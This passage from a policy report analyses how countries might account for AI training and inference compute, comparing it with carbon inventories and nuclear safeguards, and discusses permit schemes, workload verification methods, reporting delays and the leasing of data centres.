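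This is awkward for any national total, including one that assigns compute by control. Suppose one company in country A directs 10^27 FLOP, while a hundred unconnected companies in country B direct 10^25 FLOP each. Counting by control gives both countries 10^27 FLOP, and so does counting by location if each company uses chips at home. When a company rents chips in several countries, counting by control can group that compute together, while counting by location cannot. But adding the actors into one figure per state loses that information. If concentration is what matters, a state's entry should list its largest actors and runs, with or without a total.

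### What a FLOP can buy

Even two runs of the same size may not be equally risky, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Estimates from before 2025, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites, put the gain from better methods for language models at the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months. One can write this as:

effective compute = FLOP × 2^(months since the base date ÷ 9)

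At that pace, a developer could match a 30-month-old model with about a tenth of the compute, using 10^25 FLOP where the older model had needed 10^26. The pace may have changed since, but at any steady rate of progress, models trained at a fixed compute threshold become more and more capable.

The same amount of compute can train more capable models over time, a change with no close equivalent in carbon accounting. Revisions to the methane factor reflect better measurements of a gas that behaves much as it always did. A state that reported the same number of FLOP in 2023 and 2026 would have become able to train much more capable models, but its account would not show this.

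Developers also differ in how much they know. Two companies that each use 10^26 FLOP will get different models if one has better methods and keeps them secret. Effective compute would account for this difference, and Heim and Koessler think it is a better guide to risk than plain compute but much harder to measure. To measure it, an outsider would have to know the company's methods. The developer's identity therefore affects the risk even when the chips, location and total are the same, which supports the case for recording who controls the compute.

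Legal thresholds need not always fall as training methods improve. Heim and Koessler accept that better methods are a reason to lower them, but regulators have a reason to raise a threshold if experience shows that models just above it are fairly harmless. Cheaper training would also bring more small developers under the rules. France and Germany have pushed for a higher European threshold, while concern about algorithmic progress supports a lower one, though both positions start from the fact that the current number is out of date.

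Later stages of training also complicate the count. After the main run, known as pre-training, developers adjust a model with smaller sets of examples or reward it for good answers. Heim and Koessler cite research estimating that such improvements can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times the original training compute. Yet this fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute, and the most they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Those figures date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since put much more compute into the later stages, so the share is probably higher now. But if a small addition of compute can bring a large gain, a FLOP can improve a model more in one stage than in another.

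Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, partly because scaling laws describe that stage and partly because many other companies may fine-tune the same model. The EU, New York and California count the later stages too. But the European Commission generally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold is far above the 14% in Heim and Koessler's example, so a modification could add a great deal of capability and still fall below it.

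A developer can make a model more capable after training by letting it use more compute on each problem. The model may try several approaches and check its own reasoning, all with the same weights. A training threshold doesn't count this compute. When many users have the same model, the user who can devote the most chips to it may get the most dangerous performance, so the concentration of compute can matter in inference as well as in training.

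### Training in several places at once

A training run can be spread across several data centres at once. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, this way, and later that year Microsoft announced that it had linked large sites in Wisconsin and Georgia so that they could work on the same training job. Broadly, each site processes a different part of the data, and the sites exchange updates to keep their copies of the model synchronised. This exchange takes time and requires fast connections, which is one reason developers have preferred large single sites.

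The threshold applies to the whole training run, regardless of how many sites take part. If two sites each perform 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train one model, the run totals 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American threshold even though neither site passes it alone. If each site instead uses the same compute to train a separate model, neither run is above the threshold. A record of activity at each site would look the same in both cases.

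This strengthens the case for identifying who directs the work, because the developer knows that both sites serve one run. But counting by location could still work if two states each recorded the compute on their own soil, labelled it with the name of the run, and then added up the parts. A US rule on linked data centres applies a similar idea to capacity. The states would have to share information, which carbon inventories don't require, because Poland can count its power stations without knowing what Brazil's are for.

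### Effects that do add up

Some effects of compute grow with the total, most clearly electricity use. Epoch AI reports that the data centres OpenAI uses had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million average American homes. If ten companies had shared the same chips, the demand for power would have been much the same. It would also have made little difference whether the chips were training one model or a hundred.

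An account of AI's electricity demand has to include all AI compute, whoever uses it, but much of that compute has little to do with the danger from the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as recommending videos, generating images, biology, and running models from smaller companies.

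FLOP and H100-equivalents are poor units even for measuring electricity use, because chips have become more efficient and the same amount of compute now needs less electricity. Dividing OpenAI's power capacity by Epoch AI's estimates of its chips gives about 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1.1 in 2025. Epoch AI estimated the chip numbers largely from the power figures, so this fall reflects its assumptions about newer, more efficient chips. Meter readings would be a better measure of how much power data centres use.

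The number of AI agents at work, meaning copies of a model that carry out tasks with little supervision, also depends on a total:

number of agents = compute available for inference ÷ compute each agent needs

Suppose, for illustration, that one H100-equivalent can run ten agents. A million H100-equivalents could then run ten million agents, whether one company controlled the chips or fifty did. Each agent can run on separate hardware, so scattered chips are nearly as useful for this as a single large cluster.

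Adding up the number of agents may not measure the danger from them. Ten million agents that work for thousands of unrelated businesses mostly do unrelated things, but one actor that directs all ten million can aim them at the same target at once. What each agent can do also depends on the run that trained it, so the threshold matters here too. A sum is adequate for harms that each agent causes independently, such as small errors in routine work, if the agents are about equally capable and do similar jobs.

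If AI replaces workers task by task, the number of workers displaced should rise with the amount of inference that employers buy for those tasks, and who owns the chips should matter little. The relevant total excludes training, experiments, and inference for entertainment or private conversation. Even that total would give only a rough estimate of displacement, because some employers will use AI to produce more with the same staff.

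A plain sum is therefore good enough for electricity, if one counts in units of power. It is tolerable for job losses and the independent errors of many similar agents, if one counts only the relevant inference. None of these effects is a reason to prefer attribution by control. Data centres strain the power grid locally, so a government planning new power stations needs to count by location. Job losses are likely to occur where employers use the AI, which may be far from both the chips and the developer, so a government trying to anticipate them would learn most from a count by benefit.

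## Chips that serve both harmless and dangerous uses

A carbon account counts a tonne of emissions from a hospital the same as a tonne from a casino. People find some emissions easier to excuse than others, and many would cut private jet flights before home heating, but that is a judgment about who should give something up. With compute, almost everything except the electricity bill depends on the job. A cluster can search for a new antibiotic in the morning and a nerve agent in the afternoon, using the same number of FLOP for each.

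Carbon dioxide is an unwanted by-product, and a steelworks would lose nothing if its chimney stopped emitting the gas. Companies buy compute in order to use it, as a steelworks buys coal. A power company can replace coal with wind and still supply its customers with the same electricity, but no similar swap removes dangerous computation and keeps the useful kind, because both consist of the same operations on the same chips.

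A lower national total is therefore good news for carbon but ambiguous for compute. A country's annual compute could fall by half because its developers found more efficient methods, in which case they can still build everything they could before, including anything dangerous. It could also fall because they abandoned a risky training run, or because universities and hospitals lost access to chips, which would be a loss. The account would show the same fall in all three cases.

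Less compute could even make people less safe. Sastry and colleagues expect that, as methods and hardware improve, some dangerous abilities will become possible on machines too small to regulate. They argue that society will have to use its large, regulated machines to prepare defences first. Governments already treat compute as valuable by investing in domestic production and subsidising access.

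### Permits weighted by risk

In a cap-and-trade scheme, a government limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit and lets companies trade them. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply sell their spare permits to those that cannot. The European Union started the largest such market in 2005, and Christoph reports that the emissions it covers have since fallen by roughly 47%.

Christoph would apply the method to training. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to identify high-stakes training runs, then cap their total compute over some period. Developers would need permits, counted in units of compute. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings would set a multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits a run requires. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme.

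Christoph gives no figures for the multipliers, so the ones below are invented. Three developers each train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Developer | Compute used (10^26 FLOP) | Risk weight | Permits owed (10^26 units) | Share of compute | Share of permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong safeguards | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 11% |
| B, average safeguards | 2 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 22% |
| C, weak safeguards | 2 | 3 | 6 | 33% | 67% |

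If the developers come from three different countries, a plain count gives each country an equal share, while the weighted count assigns two-thirds of the total to C's country. The chips did the same amount of work in each case, so the difference comes entirely from the evaluators' judgement. If they had given C a weight of 1, its share would have been 40% instead of 67%.

The amount of training the cap allows also depends on the weights. Permits for 9 × 10^26 units would allow 18 × 10^26 FLOP if every run had a weight of 0.5, but only 3 × 10^26 FLOP if every run had a weight of 3.

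Carbon accounts also use multipliers, such as the one for methane, but that factor describes a gas and is the same for every tonne in a given account. A risk weight is specific to a developer, who has money at stake in the result. Christoph compares risk weighting to bank capital rules, which require a bank to fund more of a risky loan with shareholders' money. Christoph accepts that those rules involve a similar struggle over measurement and gaming.

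Timing is another difficulty because evaluators can't test a model before it exists. The first weight would have to be based on the developer's plans and record. The regulator could correct it later and demand more permits, much as companies in carbon markets settle their accounts after they have emitted, but by then the developer would have the model. Some of the risk also depends on how companies later distribute the model and how people adopt it. Training compute doesn't account for either, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives as one reason why it predicts risk poorly.

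Multiplying FLOP by a weight also assumes that, for a given weight, risk rises in proportion to compute. One run of 10^27 FLOP and ten runs of 10^26 would need the same number of permits unless the evaluators also adjusted the weight for size. Christoph presents the permits as one layer among several, alongside evaluations and incident reports, in keeping with the warning that compute is not harm. The scheme could make developers pay for weak safeguards even if the weights were quite rough, but it could measure each country's share of the danger only as accurately as the evaluations allowed.

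### Permits for electricity

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, take nearly the opposite approach. They would cap inference and exempt training, because they fear that a limit on training would damage research. Their aims are to reduce the emissions from AI and to help academics and smaller companies compete. Each year, a governing body would give free allowances to every company that uses more than a set amount of compute:

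allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of FLOP a company performs for inference. The benchmark is the power an efficient company would need for each FLOP. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the governing body could raise it for a company that runs on hydropower, say, or lower it for one that burns fossil fuels.

Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of inference and the benchmark allows one unit of electricity for each, so both receive 100 allowances. The first company has efficient chips and needs only 80, so it can sell 20. The second needs 125. Even if it buys all 20, it has to cut its inference to 96 units or improve its efficiency.

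This scheme is closer to carbon accounting than Christoph's because emissions are among the harms it is meant to reduce. A kilowatt-hour causes the same emissions whether a chatbot uses it to help with homework or with fraud, so the governing body doesn't need to know what anyone asked. But compute is only a proxy for emissions, which also depend on how the electricity is generated. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI's 2.5 billion daily prompts caused about 350 tons of carbon dioxide a day at the average American rate of emissions per kilowatt-hour. The same prompts would have caused very little on a grid that ran on hydropower. A government that cared only about emissions could charge power stations directly. The main reason to count compute as well is the scheme's second aim, since small, efficient companies could earn money by selling allowances.

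Their own mathematics treats compute as something companies want. In their model, the more FLOP a company uses (x), the fewer errors its AI makes, with errors equal to 1/x^k. Each FLOP costs a to run, and under the scheme a company also pays b for the allowance, or gives up the chance to sell it for b. The best choice for the company is then:

without the scheme: x = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))

with the scheme: x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

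The second figure is always lower, which is the proof that the scheme reduces compute. With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, x falls from 1 to 0.5, but errors double from 1 to 2. The company may still be better off if it has enough allowances to sell, but its users get worse answers, including those who wanted help with a diagnosis. The proof also holds each company's allowance fixed, whereas the allocation formula gives more allowances to companies that perform more inference. In practice, the scheme might limit electricity per FLOP more than it limits the total.

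*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a third plan, proposed by Larsen and colleagues, in which countries would cap their total production of chips and robots, sell tradable permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens. Selling permits before anyone builds the hardware makes the charge harder to evade. But nobody can know at that point what the chips will do, so the permits carry no risk weight. The plan relies on close monitoring of the industrial zones where the chips and robots would operate.

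### The comparison with uranium

Uranium may be a better model than carbon because, like chips, it has both harmless and dangerous uses. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share slightly to make fuel for most power stations, and much further to make a bomb. Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium, with chips as the centrifuges, data centres as the enrichment plants, and the trained model as the enriched uranium.

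They mainly take a method of keeping records from the comparison. For decades, governments and inspectors have tracked who produces nuclear material, where it goes and how people use it. Sastry and colleagues suggest similar records for chips, with serial numbers and inspections. Chips should be easier to track because a single company carries out some steps in their production, while each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear export lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But they are also harder to track because they aren't radioactive, so detectors at ports can't pick them up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and proposes that states treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. It argues that compute largely determines what an AI can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences the yield of a bomb.

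Nuclear inspectors use a unit that carbon accountants don't need, called the "significant quantity". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it as the approximate amount of nuclear material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into weapon parts, assuming it already has the necessary plants.

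| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days, if already metal |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days, if already metal |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

75 kg of uranium-235 counts as three significant quantities when highly enriched and as one otherwise. This is a kind of risk weight, but it depends on the material's form, which an inspector can measure without judging whether the owner is trustworthy.

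These quantities are still conventions. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the figure is used to set how often inspectors visit, so that nobody can divert that much material between visits. It is neither the minimum for a bomb nor a critical mass. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and because it is chronically short of money, the number has become a political issue.

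*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes something similar for compute. No unmonitored site could hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, a site at this limit would perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year, so it would need about 500 years to reach 10^26. The margin has to be wide because training methods keep improving and because someone evading the limit could link many small sites.

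AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear model altogether. It argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that governments have struggled to stop chip smuggling, and that nuclear weapons have a binary value that AI lacks. A state with one crude bomb is in a very different position from a state with none, so "enough for one weapon" is a natural unit for nuclear material. AI becomes more useful by degrees, and no amount of compute corresponds to the first bomb. This is a good objection to a single significant quantity for compute, but a weaker one to a limit for one ability, if that ability rises steeply with compute. The article also allows that superintelligence might have a binary effect.

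Copying is a more basic problem. Nuclear accountants can check a site's books with simple arithmetic:

expected stock = opening stock + material produced or received − material shipped or used up

If the material on site falls short of the expected stock, the inspectors investigate. Chips can be counted the same way, because a company that ships a thousand chips abroad has a thousand fewer. But a developer that sends its model weights to someone else still has them, and both can now run the model. Sastry and colleagues call this a significant limit of the analogy. Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon is often not enough to build one, but a person with moderate skills who downloads a model's weights can run the model without any of the compute needed to train it. A state could therefore have a dangerous model with no training compute in its account, under any rule for assigning compute.

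### What an account would have to record

If the use of compute matters, one option is to record only capacity and how quickly an actor could switch it to a dangerous use. The conversion times in the nuclear table measure this for nuclear material. They are useful because most nuclear material needs months of processing before it can be used in a weapon. A cluster that can run both harmless and dangerous jobs needs no such processing, so this method would rate nearly all large clusters as dangerous.

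A second option is to record the type of workload: training, inference, or something unrelated to AI such as weather forecasting. This would distinguish a company that trains advanced models from one that recommends videos, but it would not reveal what an inference job is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, points out that a model produces almost the same chip activity when it answers questions about sport as when it answers questions about cybersecurity.

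Recording purpose would come closest to recording risk, but purpose is hard even to define. A bank employee might ask a model to find flaws in the bank's software in order to repair them, while a thief might ask the same thing in order to steal money. The prompts, chips and answers may be identical, so that the requests differ only in who is asking and why. This is an argument for recording who controls the compute.

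Knowing who controls a chip is also a limited guide to its purpose. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a think-tank brief on sales of an advanced Nvidia chip, concludes that nobody can feasibly control who uses the chips after export or for what, so sales to civilian companies would also help military users. An account by control might correctly list a civilian company as the controller but miss the army that benefits from its work.

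### What outsiders can check today

Cloud companies already hold much of the information about how much compute their customers use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an audit in which the provider calculates each customer's compute from its usage logs, then compares the result with the hours it billed. An auditor has to trust the provider's calculations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that such records don't cover companies that own their chips and don't combine the usage of a customer who rents from several providers. It also describes identity checks like those in banking, in which a customer names its ultimate owners and states a purpose, though a dishonest customer can state a false purpose.

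Researchers have recently made progress on identifying the type of workload from outside the chip, without relying on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around one chip's power cables and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current supplied to a chip during its declared work, then looked for departures from that recording. The method flagged at least 99.9% of five-second samples of forbidden training, though it can fail if the operator tampers with the original recording.

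Kimpson's approach resembles nuclear inspection. The IAEA's definition of diversion includes removing nuclear material from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown", so inspectors don't have to prove what the missing material was for. A compute inspector could likewise check only whether the chips are doing what the operator declared.

Both experiments used a single chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from the power use of a whole data centre. During training, power rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. In tests on simulated power data, looking for this cycle caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator wasn't hiding them. Other loads with a similar cycle can also trigger false alarms.

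None of these methods shows what a customer is asking a model to do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that outsiders can verify, now or soon, the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and inference. It mentions checks on whether an industry such as healthcare or the military is using a system, but only as a possibility. Reading prompts and answers would reveal more but would greatly reduce privacy. Monitoring for unusually heavy use would be less intrusive, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that harmful inference may not be large enough to stand out.

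Some auditing methods are designed not to examine what a chip is computing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the computation itself.

Physical checks favour attributing compute by location. An inspector has to attach a power meter to a particular chip or building, and needs permission from the state where it is located. The meter can show that someone is training a model there, but the inspector has to get the customer's name from the provider's records.

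## How quickly compute changes places and hands

The customer listed in a provider's records can change within weeks. On 6 May 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had earlier acquired his AI developer xAI. Anthropic expected more than 300 megawatts of capacity, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, "within the month", according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that xAI would continue at a second site, Colossus 2. Because the chips did not move, a count by location would have shown no change.

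### Four kinds of movement

Chips take longest to move. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips start work between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia records the sale, with a middle value of about one quarter. Moving installed chips to another country would probably take at least as long, because someone would first have to remove them and find a building with enough power. Some chips also cross borders illegally, and official figures probably omit them.

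Renting a cluster to a new customer takes weeks. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while capacity ramps up. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. The agreements also cover capacity at Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, so one site may serve two competing developers. By contrast, OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts and keeps the same chips for several years, according to Epoch AI.

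Switching a cluster between inference and training doesn't require a new contract. In a company filing cited in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it divides among research, model development, customers and its own staff. TechInformed's *Anthropic turns to SpaceX for Claude capacity* reports that Colossus 1 was meant to relieve the limits on paying users of Claude, Anthropic's model, but the reported terms don't tie the chips to that use. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that leased or dedicated equipment may not suit its needs if they change. A developer may also be unable to reassign chips that a cloud company uses to offer the developer's models to its own customers. Where a cluster suits both inference and training, switching mainly means loading different software, so it probably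 takes hours or days, though this is a rough estimate.

Copying a model's weights is the fastest movement of all:

copying time = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ connection speed

*Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?* (Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues, 2025), a study for the German Environment Agency, gives a size of 176 billion weights for BLOOM, an openly available language model, and outside estimates of up to 1.8 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-4. At 16 bits per weight and 10 gigabits per second, BLOOM would take about five minutes to copy and a model of 1.8 trillion weights about 48 minutes. At a tenth of that speed, the larger model would take eight hours.

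| Movement | Typical time | Effect on a national count of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping chips to another country | About 6 weeks to 6 months from sale to use | Changes the count by location, and sometimes the count by control |
| Renting a cluster to a new customer | Weeks | Changes the count by control if the customer is from another state |
| Switching between inference and training | Probably hours to days | None |
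| Copying weights | Minutes to hours | None |

SpaceX and Anthropic are both American, so the deal did not change the American total, even if chips are counted by who controls them. If Anthropic had been French, France would have gained more than 220,000 chips by that count in about a month, without any of them leaving the United States.

### Why carbon inventories can afford to be slow

Power stations and steelworks last for decades, and a country's emissions usually change by a few per cent a year. The UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018) reflects this by allowing an inventory's latest figures to be up to two years old, or three for developing countries that need more time.

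Under the Paris Agreement, states must submit their second biennial transparency reports by 31 December 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026), though the poorest countries and small island states may report at their discretion. A country that meets the deadline with figures for 2024 may not have to report again until the end of 2028, when its newest published figures will be four years old.

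Most industrialised countries submit an inventory every year by 15 April. UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026) counts 42 submissions by early August, with figures up to 2024, and none from the United States. The group's emissions, excluding land use and forests, fell by 0.5% between 2023 and 2024. Sweden's rose by 7%, one of the larger changes. Even Ukraine's 28% fall between 2020 and 2023, which is large for carbon accounts, is small compared with changes in compute.

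Carbon accountants can therefore trade speed for accuracy. In 2026 Britain revised its estimate of its 1990 emissions by 2.3%, more than four times the whole group's change in the latest year. For most countries, a better method may improve the figures as much as adding a more recent year of data would.

### How stale a compute account becomes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1,743,000 at the end of 2025. If a report at the end of 2025 had used figures from two years earlier, it would have missed 94% of the company's compute. Treating the growth as steady gives a doubling time:

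24 months ÷ log₂(1,743,000 ÷ 103,000) ≈ 5.9 months

The share that a late report misses is then:

missing share = 1 − 2^(−lag in months ÷ 5.9)

| Age of the figures | Share of OpenAI's current capacity missing |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 94% |
| 1 year | 76% |
| 3 months | 30% |
| 1 month | 11% |

These percentages are uncertain, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. With the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2025, about 1.25 million, the two-year error is still 92%. An estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending suggests that the company's capacity grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2025, rather than 4.5, in which case a one-year lag would have missed 69% of that capacity. A country's total compute may also grow more slowly than that of one leading developer.

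Out-of-date figures distort developers' shares of compute less than their totals. If every developer's compute grew at the same rate, old figures would still give the correct shares. In practice the rates differ, but not always by much. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1,190,000 a year later. Its total grew almost sixfold, but its share of the compute held by Anthropic and OpenAI together rose only from 35% to 41%. Old figures could therefore be good enough for a rough comparison of developers but useless for enforcing a cap on compute.

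A large lease can also change the shares. Epoch AI credits SpaceX's AI division with 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about half of Anthropic's total. Colossus 1 has 220,000 chips, each counting as at least one H100-equivalent. On the end-2025 figures, moving that many from SpaceX to Anthropic would leave Anthropic with about 3.6 times as much compute as SpaceX instead of 1.9 times. SpaceX has since built more capacity and now rents some to Google too, so this shows only how large a single deal can be.

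### When a report comes too late to act on

Under an agreement to restrain AI development, reports must arrive early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. One starts six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the follower catches up.

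Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, close to OpenAI's recent pace, and that research needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. A follower that breaks the agreement later has more chips, so it catches up sooner. It needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it waits a year, and 5.7 months if it waits two years. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later, even though neither country's AI had improved.

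Inspectors therefore have to work harder as the pause goes on. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a country that was cheating. In the main example, the amount needed to make cheating unattractive is:

monitoring needed = 0.383 ÷ catch-up time in months

This gives 0.032 at the start and 0.067 after two years. But neither country gains enough from the agreement to justify more than 0.056, so the agreement becomes unworkable once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, in month 19 of the pause. If compute doubled every three months, this would happen in month 11. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement workable until almost month 32.

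Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts. Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive advantage in itself. In one version of the model, a leader that waits out a full three-year pause still reaches the most advanced level of AI before the follower that cheated. The better-supported conclusion is that a fixed reporting delay becomes more dangerous as chips accumulate. A two-year lag would be too long even at the start.

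The model gives each country a single programme with its own chips. A follower that could rent chips abroad might increase its compute within weeks, and a count by location would assign those chips to another country. Such renting is a stronger reason to record who controls the chips than the speed of growth is, because fast growth affects every kind of count.

### Moving to escape a rule

Emissions can also move. In carbon leakage, businesses avoid the cost of strict climate rules by shifting production to a country with weaker ones. A territorial account then shows a cut in the first country even if the same emissions continue elsewhere. Schmid and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that leakage through trade cancels about 13% of the cuts countries make at home.

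They apply the idea to AI data centres, distinguishing between sending work to an existing centre abroad and building future centres there. For work that companies could send abroad at short notice, the upper limit is:

shiftable energy = AI's total energy use × the smaller of the flexible share and the spare share

One study estimates that AI used 43 terawatt-hours of energy in 2024, half for training and half for inference. It assumes that 60% of training and 40% of inference could run elsewhere, which makes half the total flexible. But AI chips were already busy at least 80% of the time, so other locations had room for only about 20% of the total, or 8.6 terawatt-hours. For 2028, the same limit gives 61 of 304 terawatt-hours. The study also gives a flexible load of 138 terawatt-hours for 2028, although its stated assumptions yield about 120. The difference doesn't affect the result, because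 spare capacity is the tighter limit either way.

Schmid and colleagues used their own judgement to estimate the flexible shares because they found no published figures. Training is usually not urgent and can run far from a model's users, but privacy law or the time needed to transfer huge datasets may tie it to one place. Inference often has to be quick, but distance alone seldom makes it too slow. Conversation still feels natural with a round-trip delay of up to 300 milliseconds, and an early video conference stayed within that limit over a 27,000-kilometre connection.

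Schmid and colleagues expect only moderate leakage from carbon prices. AI companies are racing to expand, can pass higher costs to customers, and often care more about getting a reliable power supply soon than about its price. German data centres spent about €2 billion on electricity in 2022. The same electricity would have cost about €0.75 billion at average American industrial prices. The rise in Europe's carbon price between 2018 and 2021 accounts for only about €220 million of the German bill. One expert they interviewed said that even the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023 had not driven many customers of shared data centres out of Europe.

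A rule on compute could cause more movement than a carbon price does. A carbon price adds a little to a developer's costs, while a rule that blocks or delays a training run could make the developer lose a lead over its rivals. Spare capacity also doesn't firmly limit how much compute one customer can move. SpaceX was willing to give up a whole site, so Anthropic didn't have to find 220,000 idle chips.

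Schmid and colleagues don't expect the EU's AI Act to push computing abroad, because it applies wherever the chips are. Leakage is therefore a good argument against rules that depend only on the chips' location, but a weaker one for counting compute by who controls it, since the Act avoids leakage by regulating access to the EU market. If compute were counted by control, a company might also respond by moving its headquarters or working through a foreign subsidiary.

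### Does mobility favour counting by control?

Suppose an operator in country A has 100,000 chips. A company from country B rents them from January to June, and a company from country C rents them from July to December.

| Rule | Count on 31 December | Average over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A: 100,000 | A: 100,000 |
| Control | C: 100,000 | B: 50,000; C: 50,000 |

A year-end count of who controls the chips leaves out B's company, even though it may have completed a dangerous training run in the spring. The yearly average includes that company, much as an emissions inventory includes a power station that closed in June. But the average doesn't show who can use the chips now. If C's company leaves in January, both figures for control will be out of date before publication, while the figure for location will still be correct.

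New chips make counts by location and counts by control go out of date at the same rate. A change of customer affects only the count by control, so counting by location has a slight advantage if mobility is the only consideration. A developer that keeps its total steady while moving its work from rented chips in one country to rented chips in another can change the count by location but not the count by control, though the host countries may find new customers for their chips and so keep their counts steady.

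Stability isn't a decisive advantage of counting by location, however. The count stays correct when the customer changes because it leaves the customer out, and the risk may depend on who the customer is. Counting by control requires updating the figures more often. The notice period matters as well as the length of the lease. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX runs for three years, but the chips could have a different customer three months after either side gives notice.

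### Reporting by date or by event

States could require reports on fixed dates, as climate treaties do, or whenever someone sells chips, leases them or changes their use. If every country had to report its 31 December capacity by the following April, the lease of Colossus 1 would first appear in April 2027, about eleven months after the announcement. If the parties instead had two weeks to report a new lease, the time the EU gives developers to notify it about a large training run, the record would have changed in May 2026. The rule would have to specify which event triggers a report, because Anthropic's capacity ramped up over two months. A report at signing would give the earliest warning, but only a later report could confirm how many chips the customer received.

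A report of a sale is especially useful because it would let regulators see growth coming. Epoch AI assumes that chips start running about six weeks to six months after they are sold. Two companies know about each lease, so a regulator can compare their reports. If a lease report names both the customer and the data centre, states can use it to count compute by control or by location.

Changes of use are harder to report. A developer might move chips between training and inference every day, often without anyone else knowing. A workable rule would need a minimum size for reportable changes, such as a certain number of chips assigned to one training run for more than a week. A US rule on remote access to AI chips already has a change-of-use clause.

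Event reports also depend on companies sending them, so a missing report can mean either that nothing happened or that a company hid a sale or move. Regular chip counts help to tell the two apart. *Summary* (2026), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, suggests that international inspectors could visit data centres to count chips, perhaps under an arrangement like the START treaty on nuclear weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes starting from declarations and then checking that permitted activities account for all large-scale use of compute. Inspectors could compare reported sales and moves with the chips in the building, much as nuclear inspectors check a site's records.

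The two methods therefore work best together, with event reports to keep the record current and inspections to find what companies left out. Neither would catch the copying of model weights, because copying doesn't change the number of chips.

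## Who controls compute: owners, operators, customers and states

When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it gained the right to choose what the chips there would do. SpaceX still owned the site and could end the lease on 90 days' notice. The US government had authority over both companies. Each of the three had a different kind of control over the data centre, so anyone who attributes compute by control has to decide which kind to count.

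### What each party can do

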